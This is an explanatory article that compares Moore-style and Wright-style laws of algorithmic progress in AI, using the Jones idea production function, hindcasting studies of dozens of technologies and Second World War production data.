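# Does algorithmic progress in AI track elapsed time or cumulative research effort?

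## The two laws and where their predictions part

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence means better algorithms, data or training methods that let a model reach the same performance with less computing power. The other main route to more capable models is scale, in which developers buy more chips and run them for longer. Most estimates put algorithmic progress at several-fold a year, with very wide margins of error.

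On one view, AI algorithms improve by a steady percentage each year, as computer chips do in Moore's law, and the amount of research matters little. On another, progress depends on how much research the field has done in total, as in Wright's law for manufacturing costs. While research effort grew steadily, the choice between these views made little practical difference. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and they think AI could take over most AI research within a few years. If that happens, research effort will leave its old trend, and the two views will give very different forecasts of progress.

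### Counting progress in saved compute

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, proposed holding performance fixed and tracking how far the training compute needed to reach it had fallen. It argued that raw test scores are a poor guide to overall progress because different tests use different units, and because raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is a much greater achievement than raising it from 89% to 94%. Compute gives a common unit. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) follows the same convention and counts one method as twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the compute.

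For a single new method, the corresponding number is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model with the method and C′ is the larger amount estimated to be needed to reach the same performance without it. They devised the measure for techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but the definition works for any improvement.

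Suppose a developer spends 10^24 FLOP training a model that correctly answers 60% of a set of exam questions. With cleaner training data, the same compute produces a model that answers 70%. Reaching 70% without the cleaner data would have taken 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the compute-equivalent gain is 5. The second model's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain, is 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

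A stands for that accumulated gain, measured from some starting date. Hernandez and Brown multiplied growth in training compute by growth in efficiency to estimate how much the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew between 2012 and 2018. Training compute had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency at one image-recognition task 25-fold, for a combined growth of about 7.5 million-fold. They described this estimate as more speculative than the rest of their work.

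Reducing progress to one number has drawbacks. It assumes that a method saves compute by the same factor in small and large training runs, which is false for some important methods. It also leaves open how to count abilities that no earlier system had; Chan and colleagues call it "frustratingly" unclear how A should trade efficiency off against new capability. The word "algorithmic" may also mislead, since much of the gain could come from better data, so the research organisation Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress". Still, both laws have to describe some quantity, and training efficiency is the one researchers have measured most.

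### From chips and aircraft to AI

Gordon Moore wrote in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had risen by "roughly a factor of two per year". He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components per chip by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore judged in 1975 that the industry had kept to this projection, but he lowered his forecast for future growth to a doubling every two years.

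Later writers turned Moore's observation about one product into a general claim about technologies. In the version that Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time. Applied to AI training, the time law is

A = A₀·e^(gt)

where A₀ is efficiency at the start, t is the number of years since, and g is a constant growth rate. If g is 1.10, efficiency triples every year. Research does not appear in the formula at all. As Nagy and colleagues put it, progress under Moore's law depends on time "rather than controllable factors such as research and development".

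The elapsed-time law is more sensible if it assumes that researchers keep working. Once a field is established, the speed of progress would then depend on something other than the number of researchers, such as how long an experiment takes or how long one idea needs to mature before the next can build on it. Taken literally, the law predicts that efficiency would triple next year even if every AI researcher stopped working, which hardly anyone can believe.

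Wright's law is the older of the two. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of an airplane's cost against its place in the production sequence. The points fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales, as Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of wartime bomber production. This means that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. In the simplest fit to Mishina's data on Boeing's B-17 bomber, labour hours per airframe fall by 27.9% with every doubling.

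One can state the same law for performance instead of cost. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) gives performance as a constant times cumulative production raised to a power. With research in the place of production, this becomes the cumulative-effort law:

A = B·Q^w

Here Q is the total research effort to date, B is a constant, and w determines how much efficiency rises as Q grows. Doubling Q multiplies efficiency by 2^w, so efficiency doubles if w = 1 and quadruples if w = 2.

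There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact form of Wright's law. Wright had data on fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in the other, too few to calculate a meaningful monthly rate of output, so he had little choice but to use the sequence number. The only justifications for the straight line on log scales were convenience and, later, a good fit. Mishina also notes that if cumulative output is only a proxy for experience, elapsed time might be an equally good one. Economists were studying that alternative by the 1960s. It makes sense if the passage of time, not production, drives improvement, and Mishina suggests calling it "learning by thinking", as opposed to learning by doing. Whether algorithmic progress in AI tracks elapsed time or cumulative research effort is a new version of the same question.

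Developers can copy a trained model at will, so AI has no obvious equivalent of the thousandth bomber for Q to count. But in Nagy and colleagues' account, Wright's law uses cumulative production only as a proxy for the effort people have put in. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews work by critics who object that the simple version of the law leaves out research and development, which drives much of the improvement. Counting research instead of units produced partly addresses this objection.

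Research effort in AI could be measured in researcher-years, money, published papers, or experiments or the computing power spent on them, but all of these measures have flaws. One of the sets of estimates that Chan and colleagues use is based on the number of distinct authors who have published in a given area of AI. If the area is defined too narrowly, the count leaves out people in neighbouring areas whose work also matters, and if it is defined too widely, the count includes people who contributed nothing. *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), gives the example of chess programs, where the relevant effort could be that of the people working on the best chess engines or of everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count often grows far faster, because it starts from a lower base. The faster Q grows,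 the smaller the w inferred from the same gains in efficiency.

### One formula that contains both laws

The two laws look like rivals, but both are special cases of an equation from economics. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy, and economists have since applied it to computer chips, crops and medicines. Formulas of this kind, which link research effort to the growth of a technology, go by the name of idea production functions. In the notation of Erdil and colleagues, Jones's reads

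(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency at a given moment. On the right, I is research effort per year (Q is the running total of I), and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the pace responds to the effort at that moment. Doubling the pace takes twice the effort at λ = 1 and four times the effort at λ = 0.5. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes this diminishing return as researchers "stepping on toes", meaning that people working at the same time duplicate one another's results and spend time on coordination.

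The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further gains become as efficiency rises. Gains become harder because researchers find the easy ideas first, which is called the "fishing-out effect". If β is 0.5 and efficiency has quadrupled, the same effort produces half the original growth rate.

When both exponents are zero, the right side reduces to θ. Growth is then constant regardless of research effort, which is the time law with g = θ. Both exponents must be zero because if λ is zero but β is positive, progress does not depend on research effort but still slows over the years.

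Now set λ = 1 and keep β above zero. Multiplying both sides by A^β gives

A^(β−1)·dA/dt = θ·I

The left side equals the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. So A^β rises by βθ for every unit of research, and adding this up from the starting date gives

A^β = A₀^β + βθ·Q

where Q counts effort since that date. As research piles up, the starting term A₀^β becomes negligible. What remains is A proportional to Q^(1/β), the cumulative-effort law with w = 1/β. (The starting term acts like a stock of earlier research. Counting effort from the true beginning of the field would absorb it into Q.)

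A third case, with λ = 1 and β = 0, fits neither law. Ideas never get harder to find, and doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Erdil and colleagues identify this as the economist Paul Romer's 1990 growth model. Under constant effort it produces the same exponential growth as the time law, so steady growth from a constant workforce would not by itself prove that research effort is irrelevant.

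Values of λ between 0 and 1 describe a world in which effort and time both count, and it is possible to say how much each counts. Take a total effort E and spread it evenly over T years, so that yearly effort is E/T. By the same steps as before, each year adds βθ·(E/T)^λ to A^β. Over T years the addition is

βθ·E^λ·T^(1−λ)

The two exponents sum to one. Progress depends only on total effort when λ = 1 and only on time when λ = 0.

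A programme that employs 100 people for ten years and a crash programme that employs 1,000 people for one year both do 1,000 researcher-years of work. If λ is 1, both add the same amount to A^β. If λ is 0.5, the crash programme adds 32% as much as the slow one, and if λ is 0 it adds a tenth as much, because it had a tenth of the time. Ord's version of the equation caps λ at 1. A value above 1 would mean that doing the same work with more people in less time makes it more productive, which might happen if researchers learn a lot from colleagues.

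Whether progress follows time or effort therefore depends on how large λ is. But a single exponent may be too crude a measure. Chan and colleagues list duplicated work under diminishing returns, and treat processes that take a long time, such as training runs of three months or more, as a separate obstacle. More researchers could in principle learn to avoid duplicating work, but they could not finish a three-month run in a week without changing the run.

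### Why steady growth hides the difference

λ is hard to estimate from the historical record because of an algebraic relationship that the political scientist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979, according to Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors*.

Suppose the time law holds, so A = A₀·e^(gt), and suppose cumulative effort also grows exponentially, at rate n:

Q = Q₀·e^(nt)

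Solve the second equation for time, which gives t = (1/n)·ln(Q/Q₀), and put the result into the first:

A = A₀·(Q/Q₀)^(g/n)

This is the cumulative-effort law, with w = g/n, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of cumulative effort. The derivation doesn't assume that research has any effect. Even if efficiency depends only on time, plotting it against cumulative research on log scales will give a perfectly straight line, and an analyst could easily mistake its slope for the return on research. Conversely, if efficiency depends only on research and research grows steadily, efficiency plotted against the date will appear to follow a law of time.

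Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, extended Sahal's relationship from production to any measure of effort. They treated the time law as fundamental and described Wright's law as its "shadow" in cases where designs change. The algebra is equally consistent with Wright's law being the fundamental one. Sahal's relationship holds closely in data on dozens of technologies, which makes it hard to separate the two laws by fitting curves.

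The Jones formula makes the difficulty more precise. If effort and efficiency both grow at constant rates, the right side of the equation has to stay constant, so the drag from rising A must exactly offset the push from rising I. That requires βg = λn, or

g = λn/β

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this relation for technology in general, and warns that λ is hard to separate from β. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, r. On a steady path, r equals g/n, which is also Sahal's w, and data from that path can't determine λ and β separately. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.6 would produce the same steady-path data as one with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, although the first would respond much more sharply to a sudden burst of research. Epoch AI explains r by saying that doubling cumulative effort raises efficiency by a factor of 2^r. Off the steady path, that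 holds exactly only if λ is 1.

Real research effort doesn't grow perfectly exponentially, but its fluctuations are little help in telling the two laws apart, because adding up the years smooths most of them out. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that if yearly production grows exponentially with random fluctuations, cumulative production also grows exponentially, with smaller fluctuations.

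The history of AI makes the two laws hard to tell apart. Hernandez and Brown raised the possibility of an "algorithmic Moore's Law", but they also noted that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and thought rising investment was probably important for sustaining the pace of progress. Their efficiency measurements are compatible with either explanation. Ho and colleagues assumed the time law in their statistical model, which multiplies a language model's size and its training data by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, and then estimated the growth rates. A good fit from such a model shows that progress was fairly steady, but not that the passage of time caused it.

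### When effort leaves its trend

The two laws make different predictions once research effort stops growing at its usual rate. Suppose, for illustration, that training efficiency has tripled every year while cumulative research effort has doubled. The exponent w is then ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.58. As long as both trends continue, both laws predict that efficiency will rise 3-fold in the next year and 243-fold in five years.

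The two laws make different predictions if yearly effort stops growing, meaning the field keeps its current people and machines but adds no more. If all research up to today counts as one unit, and that total has been doubling yearly, current effort is ln 2, or about 0.69 units a year. After one year of flat effort the total is 1.69 units, and under the effort law efficiency has risen by a factor of 1.69^1.58, or about 2.3. After five years the total is 4.47 units and efficiency has risen 11-fold, compared with 243-fold under the time law.

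If yearly effort instead jumps tenfold overnight and stays at the new level, the first year adds 6.9 units of research, bringing the total to 7.9. Efficiency rises about 27-fold, compared with 3-fold under the time law.

The table adds an intermediate case with λ = 0.5. All the columns match before the change, because r is 1.58 in the first two and the third has the same tripling built in. Each entry is the factor by which efficiency has grown since the change.

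| Yearly effort from today | After | Cumulative-effort law (λ = 1) | Intermediate (λ = 0.5) | Time law (λ = β = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 1 year | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | 5 years | 243 | 243 | 243 |
| Stays flat | 1 year | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3 |
| | 5 years | 11 | 24 | 243 |
| Jumps tenfold, then stays flat | 1 year | 27 | 10 | 3 |
| | 5 years | 290 | 370 | 243 |

Under the cumulative-effort law (last row), a one-time tenfold increase in research effort puts the field far ahead of the old trend at first, but only slightly ahead after five years and behind a few months later. This is because the old trend depended on effort that kept doubling, which eventually adds more than a single jump of any size. The intermediate case gains less in the first year but more by the fifth, because matching the same past with a smaller λ also requires a smaller β, so ideas run out more slowly.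 For progress to stay faster than the old trend, effort would have to keep growing, which could happen if better AI systems did the research.

The example also suggests that a sudden tenfold increase in research would test the two laws much better than a freeze. One year into a freeze, the effort law predicts a 2.3-fold gain and the time law a 3-fold gain. Current measurements are far too imprecise to distinguish these. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. One year after a tenfold increase, the predicted gains would be 27-fold and 3-fold, a difference large enough to detect even in data this rough.

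## Forecasting tests on dozens of technologies

AI has only a short record on which to test the two laws, but manufacturing has cost and production figures for many unrelated products, some covering decades. Nagy and colleagues collected yearly data on 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and refined sugar, in unbroken series of 10 to 39 years. They describe their study as the first statistically rigorous comparison of the competing laws. They measured progress as the fall in the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. This measure is crude, because a transistor in a modern chip is very different from one sold separately decades ago, but it applies to every product they studied.

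### Six formulas and one scoring rule

The study compared six formulas. In each, the logarithm of unit cost is a linear function of the quantities in the table, with production also expressed as a logarithm.

| Formula | What determines unit cost |
|---|---|
| Moore | The date |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | The current year's production |
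| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | The current year's production, and cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Nordhaus | The date and cumulative production |

Goddard's formula describes economies of scale. Goods are cheap because factories are making a lot of them now, and past experience counts for nothing.

The researchers tested the formulas by hindcasting. They picked a past year, fitted each formula to the earlier data, forecast the cost in every later year, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They then repeated this with other starting years. The score was the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so forecasting twice the actual cost and forecasting half of it counted as equally large errors.

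Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, and the hindcasts gave it an advantage by supplying the production level that the industry actually reached. Someone using it to forecast future costs would have to predict production too, whereas Moore's law requires only a date.

### A near-tie

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The errors from Moore's law grew faster at long range, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Goddard's formula did significantly worse than the others at short range. That suggests past production carries some information that current production lacks, which would make sense if manufacturers learn from experience. But annual output rarely fell much for any product in the database, and larger declines would have been a harder test of Goddard's formula.

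A typical forecast was off by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of 3 after twenty. These figures come from a statistical model that Nagy and colleagues fitted to 37,745 forecast errors. With errors measured in base-10 logarithms, the square root of the error grew roughly in a straight line with the length of the forecast. It started between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the forecasting formula, and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 a year.

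The choice of law made little difference compared with errors of this size. Across the laws, combining the lowest starting error with the slowest error growth gives a twenty-year error of 2.6-fold, and combining the highest with the fastest gives 3.7-fold. The gap between any two actual laws was smaller than that. The same calculation across technologies gives 1.1-fold and 23-fold. Nagy and colleagues put the variation between technologies at about ten times the variation between laws. Beer, sodium, sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

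### Why two explanations forecast worse than one

Nordhaus's formula combines the effects of time and production, with the size of each estimated from the data. It fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so poor and erratic that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. They attributed this to over-fitting.

The trouble is that time and the logarithm of cumulative production rise together almost in lockstep, so the data can't show which of them deserves the credit. Suppose the logarithm of cost falls by 0.10 a year while the logarithm of cumulative production rises by 0.20. With a as the yearly effect of time and c as the effect of production, the formula fits perfectly whenever

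a + 0.20c = −0.10

One solution attributes the whole fall in cost to time (a = −0.10, c = 0), and another attributes it all to production (a = 0, c = −0.5). In a third (a = 0.20, c = −1.5), costs would rise every year if production didn't grow. All three fit the past exactly. If the growth rate of production then halves, log cost will keep falling by 0.10 a year under the first solution, fall by 0.05 a year under the second, and rise by 0.05 a year under the third.

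In real data, small random fluctuations determine which solution fits best. A formula with only one explanatory variable avoids this problem only by assuming which variable matters. So if Moore's or Wright's law does well in a hindcast, that doesn't show that its variable was the right one to keep.

### Sahal's relationship in the data

Nagy and colleagues also checked whether Sahal's relationship explained the near-tie. For each technology, they separately measured how fast cost fell, how fast cumulative production grew, and Wright's exponent w. If both trends are exponential, w should equal the first rate divided by the second. The measured exponents clustered tightly around that prediction.

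Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. The fit ranged from very good to rather poor, and some of the series were short and noisy, but none clearly departed from the pattern.

The hindcasts would therefore have come out nearly level whichever law was true, so the near-tie is very weak evidence about causes. Nagy and colleagues wrote that separating the two laws would require enough examples in which production did not grow exponentially, and their database had none. They suspected that Moore's law would do significantly worse over longer periods, because other research had found that information technologies improve faster than exponentially over long spans.

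### Forecasting without any production data

A good forecast may not need production data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested Moore's law alone, in a different statistical form. Nagy and colleagues had fitted a trend line to all the past data and extended it, so next year's forecast could be far from the latest observed cost. Farmer and Lafond instead treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is last year's value plus a constant average change and a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so an industry that has a bad year continues from its new position instead of returning to the old trend line.

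They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that improved by a statistically significant amount over the whole period. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. Their results therefore describe how steadily a technology improves if it improves at all, and that condition is easier to check in hindsight than in advance.

Each hindcast used only six years of data, enough for five yearly changes, and looked up to 20 years ahead. That produced 6,391 forecasts. In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

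τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used. The first term comes from new shocks, which pile up over time. The second comes from having estimated the average rate of change on limited data, and it overtakes the first once the forecast looks further ahead than the record looks back. The actual errors grew with time at close to this rate, although they were larger than the simple model predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, and the model matched the errors once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this.

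This supports the time law as a forecasting tool. It does not show whether time is the cause, because the study did not test production as an alternative. Fast-improving technologies were also much less predictable from year to year. DNA sequencing, whose costs fell by more than half in an average year, was both the fastest-improving of the 53 technologies and the most erratic.

Lafond, Farmer and others put Wright's law into the same form in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and compared it with Moore's law on 51 technologies. The change in log cost each year depended on the change in log cumulative production. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though its forecasts used the true future production figures. When one law overestimated a cost, the other usually overestimated it by a similar amount. For solar panels, the two laws implied almost identical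 average yearly changes in log cost, −0.1209 and −0.1213.

Their analysis shows that the extra information helped so little because cumulative production hardly fluctuates. Knowing future production improves a forecast only if production departs from its trend, and past fluctuations make Wright's exponent easier to estimate. In their data, the growth rate of annual output of styrene, a raw material for plastics, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for cumulative output.

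Another reason to discount the close agreement is that most series start some time after the product was invented, so the true cumulative total is unknown. The researchers estimated the missing production by assuming that it had grown at the same average rate as in the recorded years. This assumption is reasonable, but it fills the gap with the steady growth that makes the laws agree. Many of the series also came from published studies of experience curves, which probably favour products that such curves fit well.

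Unlike the two larger studies, which found a near-tie, an earlier test by Alberth in 2008 found Wright's law vastly superior to a time trend. Alberth used different technologies and measured forecast horizons in doublings of production instead of years. The larger studies seem a better guide to typical forecasting performance, but the result depends partly on the sample and the scoring.

### Patents in place of production

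All of these tests measure effort by production, but the relevant effort for AI is research. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee and colleagues used patents, which are a closer measure of research. They tested how well performance in 28 areas of technology followed an exponential in time and how well it followed a power law in patents.

Time fitted the data much better than patents did. An exponential in time accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the logarithm of performance in all 28 areas, while the power law in patents accounted for less than half in nine of them. Sahal's relationship was accurate when performance and patents both grew exponentially and the power law also fitted well. The 2014 working-paper version of *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* adds that where patents did not grow exponentially, the relationship gave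 poor estimates, yet performance still followed Moore's law. Magee and colleagues therefore treat the time law as fundamental where designs change, although they allow that experience curves may suit a single design in one factory.

This is the best evidence for the time law in this group of studies, because it comes from cases where measured effort departed from exponential growth and performance did not. But it has two weaknesses. First, patents are a poor measure of research effort, since companies differ in how readily they file them, and a poor measure would fit performance poorly even if research drove all the progress. Second, *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* tested how well curves fitted past data, which is the kind of test that Nordhaus's formula passed.

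According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Magee and colleagues used annual patent output, whereas Wright's law concerns the running total. A running total would have been smoother and might have fitted better. If annual patenting in some areas was roughly level, Romer's growth model (λ = 1, β = 0) would also produce steady exponential improvement. The finding would then be evidence against the cumulative-effort law, but it would not show that effort is irrelevant.

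### A slowdown in solar power

More recent work has not settled which law forecasts better. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods, describes a study by Meng and colleagues that addressed a different question, comparing forecasts based on both laws with expert judgment for six energy technologies. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) write in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that Moore's and Wright's laws are the two best statistical methods yet found for forecasting average global costs, and that which is better "remains an open question".

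Solar power may eventually test whether costs follow elapsed time (Moore's law) or cumulative production (Wright's law). If solar and wind capacity kept growing at current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Under Moore's law, solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Baumgärtner and Farmer get $12 to $15 under Wright's law and plausible deployment scenarios.

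Even that test would be weak, because the two forecasts differ by a factor of less than 2, while the typical twenty-year error in the hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues was a factor of 3. Wind power would be even less informative. Turbines have become cheaper, but the other costs of building a wind farm have shown no long-term decline. Those costs limit how far the total can fall, and neither law predicts this limit when applied to the total alone.

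### From unit costs to training efficiency

The measure of progress carries over fairly well to AI, because a fall in the training compute needed for a given performance resembles a fall in the unit cost of solar panels.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses research labour as the input in its basic model of AI progress, but none of the large hindcasting studies tested that measure of effort. Production can lower costs through bigger factories and cheaper bulk purchases, which have no close counterpart in the discovery of a better training method. Technologies can also improve substantially before anyone produces them in quantity, as Funk and Magee noted in 2015. That is a problem for a law based on production, but not for one based on research, because laboratories may have been working hard all along. The accuracy of Wright's law forecasts for chemicals is therefore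 only indirect evidence for or against a cumulative-effort law in AI.

The hindcasts are more useful for estimating how much noise to expect. Farmer and Lafond fitted two simple curves relating a technology's rate of improvement to the size of its yearly shocks. For a technology whose efficiency triples every year, these curves imply shocks with a standard deviation of 0.54 to 0.86 in natural logarithms. That rate is slightly beyond the range of the data, in which even DNA sequencing improved only about 2.3-fold a year, and AI may not follow the same pattern. With shocks of that size and six years of past data, the simple random-walk formula gives a standard error of roughly 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold for a one-year forecast and roughly 6-fold to 15-fold for a five-year forecast.

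In the earlier example of a freeze in research effort, the predictions of the time law and the cumulative-effort law differed by a factor of only 1.3 after one year, which would be too small to detect with noise of this size. After five years they differed by a factor of about 22, still less than two standard errors. With a tenfold jump in effort, they differed by a factor of nine within one year, which is between two and four standard errors.

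## Cases where production changed suddenly

Production in the hindcast databases grew too smoothly for researchers to tell the two laws apart. A better test would use an industry whose output suddenly departed from its trend, and wartime factories come closest. Other researchers have examined company and government records to find out what was lowering costs.

### How a learning curve can appear without learning

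The economist Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned that steady growth can produce a convincing learning curve in an industry that learns nothing. A product may get cheaper for reasons unrelated to its own production, such as better materials from another industry. Suppose these outside reasons lower its cost at rate h while cumulative production grows at rate n. If w is the true learning exponent, production experience lowers cost at a further rate of w·n. An analyst who leaves out h will credit the whole fall to production and find

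fitted exponent = w + h/n

More data of the same kind won't remove the error. If costs fall by 3% a year for outside reasons, production grows by 10% a year and true learning is zero, the fitted exponent is 0.3, which looks like a 19% cost reduction for every doubling of cumulative production. A government that paid for an extra doubling would get none of that saving. The error is larger when production grows more slowly. At 5% growth, the exponent would be 0.6, for an apparent saving of 34% per doubling.

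Sahal's relationship is the case where w is zero. Nordhaus adds that the problem remains when some of the learning is real, because the fitted exponent then mixes the two effects.

Causation can also run from price to production, because falling prices attract buyers. If demand would otherwise be flat, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by 2%, production grows twice as fast as cost falls. The fitted exponent is then 0.5 even if experience has no effect, in which case it measures only how strongly buyers respond to price.

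Not every jump in production is a useful test. An invention that halves the cost of a product may double its sales, and the extra production will then seem to explain the lower cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, cite simulations from 2012 in which a standard regression found an effect of experience even though cost depended only on time and random shocks. A good test needs production to leave its exponential path for a reason unrelated to the product's cost.

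### War orders as an outside shock

American military production in the Second World War nearly meets both conditions. US defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. Orders then levelled off and fell, and they kept changing as commanders revised their plans.

Military need drove the build-up much more than price did. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". The government's criteria for placing contracts included price in 1940, but a shorter list issued in March 1942 did not. The new list put speed of delivery first, followed by keeping the best facilities for the hardest items and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery.

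Costs still somewhat influenced orders. The government may have preferred the cheaper of two similar aircraft, and a company that performed well could expect repeat business. But most manufacturers were working near full capacity, which limited how much the government could favor the most efficient ones. An army also needs ships, trucks and ammunition together, so it can't just buy more of whatever has become cheapest.

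The study included the M-20, an armoured car made by Ford. Production began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car fell more or less continuously throughout. This is evidence against Goddard's formula, in which cost depends on current output. It is weaker evidence for Wright's law over Moore's, since both cumulative production and time kept increasing while output fell.

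Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. The first contains 152 monthly series on labour hours, of which 124 are for aircraft, 23 for Ford products and five for ships. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, using a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third contains contract price indices for the War Department and its branches.

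The basic regression is simple:

change in log cost = −h − w·(change in log cumulative production)

The constant h captures improvement that arrives at the same rate every month. Any typical fall in cost in months when cumulative production hardly grew therefore counts towards h, and larger falls in months of rapid growth count towards w. The two effects can be separated only if experience and time are not too closely correlated. Their correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.86 across the three datasets, compared with more than 0.9 in an older study of the chemical industry. Correlations near the top of that range still make the effects hard to separate.

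### Splitting the credit between experience and time

On average, experience and time explained similar shares of the fall in costs, but the split differed between datasets.

| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Fall per doubling of experience | Share due to experience | Share due to time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 4% | 40% | 60% |
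| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 46% | 54% |

In the labour data, cumulative production grew by about 20% a month. Multiplying that by the estimated exponent of 0.217 gives a monthly cost reduction of 4.4%. The time trend accounts for the other 2.2%. Current output had a negligible effect once the researchers controlled for experience and time.

The results also show roughly how large Nordhaus's bias was in practice. Leaving out the time trend raises the estimated exponent modestly in the labour data, from 0.217 to 0.253, but by almost 80% in the other two datasets.

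*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version of the study, still concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions". The evidence that both mattered is stronger than the evidence for an even split. When Lafond and colleagues compared the levels of labour hours instead of their monthly changes, the time trend shrank to about 0.4% a month and was no longer statistically significant. In the contract data, neither effect was significant when the basic regression included both. The effect of experience vanished when each branch had its own time trend, although the margins of error were wide. That analysis also left out the branch responsible for clothing and other common goods, whose prices had risen.

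Experience before the war is another source of uncertainty. American factories built around 60,000 planes before the war and about 300,000 during it, so the researchers assumed that, for every aircraft model in the unit-cost data, manufacturers had started with experience equal to 20% of that model's wartime output. Other assumptions often gave time a larger role, but time's share never rose above about 70% within the limits the researchers considered plausible.

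Neither share is a direct estimate of λ, the exponent on research effort. In the wartime regression, costs would keep falling at rate h even if the factory stopped work, whereas in the Jones formula, progress stops when research stops unless λ is zero. The results are evidence against both pure laws in manufacturing, but they don't show what a tenfold increase in research would do.

The researchers also lacked monthly figures on research and development for each product. Wartime research grew very fast, so the time trend and cumulative production could both have captured some of its effects. Much of that research was meant to improve weapons rather than make them cheaper, which may have limited the problem.

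### Research, machinery and experience

A learning curve can include cost reductions that came from research rather than production experience. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, fitted standard learning curves to 221 specialty chemicals from one large American producer. They then used detailed cost and research records and information from staff to find out why some products had improved more than others. The products with the strongest apparent learning had been the targets of specific projects, particularly research into better production processes. Production experience had generally not prompted or informed that research.

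Cumulative output still mattered because it helped predict future sales, and therefore the return on research. Suppose a process improvement costs $200,000 to develop and saves $1 per kilogram. It is worth developing for a chemical that will sell a million kilograms, but not for one that will sell 100,000. The chemical that sells more therefore also gets the research, and anyone who fits a learning curve to its costs will attribute the savings to output.

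This explanation probably applies less well to the war. Contracts generally let the government renegotiate payments later based on actual costs, so manufacturers had little direct incentive to cut costs. If costs had depended only on that incentive, they should have fallen slowly. However, the hope of further orders gave manufacturers some motivation, and the government was paying for research.

*The Learning Curve and Pricing in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1984) also linked steeper learning curves to research spending. Across 37 chemical products, learning followed cumulative industry output and investment rather than calendar time. That counts against the time law, but the candidate causes in this older study had correlations above 0.9, so its data were poorly suited to telling them apart.

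The Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War, were once the standard example of learning by doing. Sixteen yards delivered 2,580 of them to one basic design, and labour hours per ship fell by 12% to 24% each time a yard's cumulative output doubled. An influential 1965 analysis found that calendar time had no significant effect after controlling for cumulative output.

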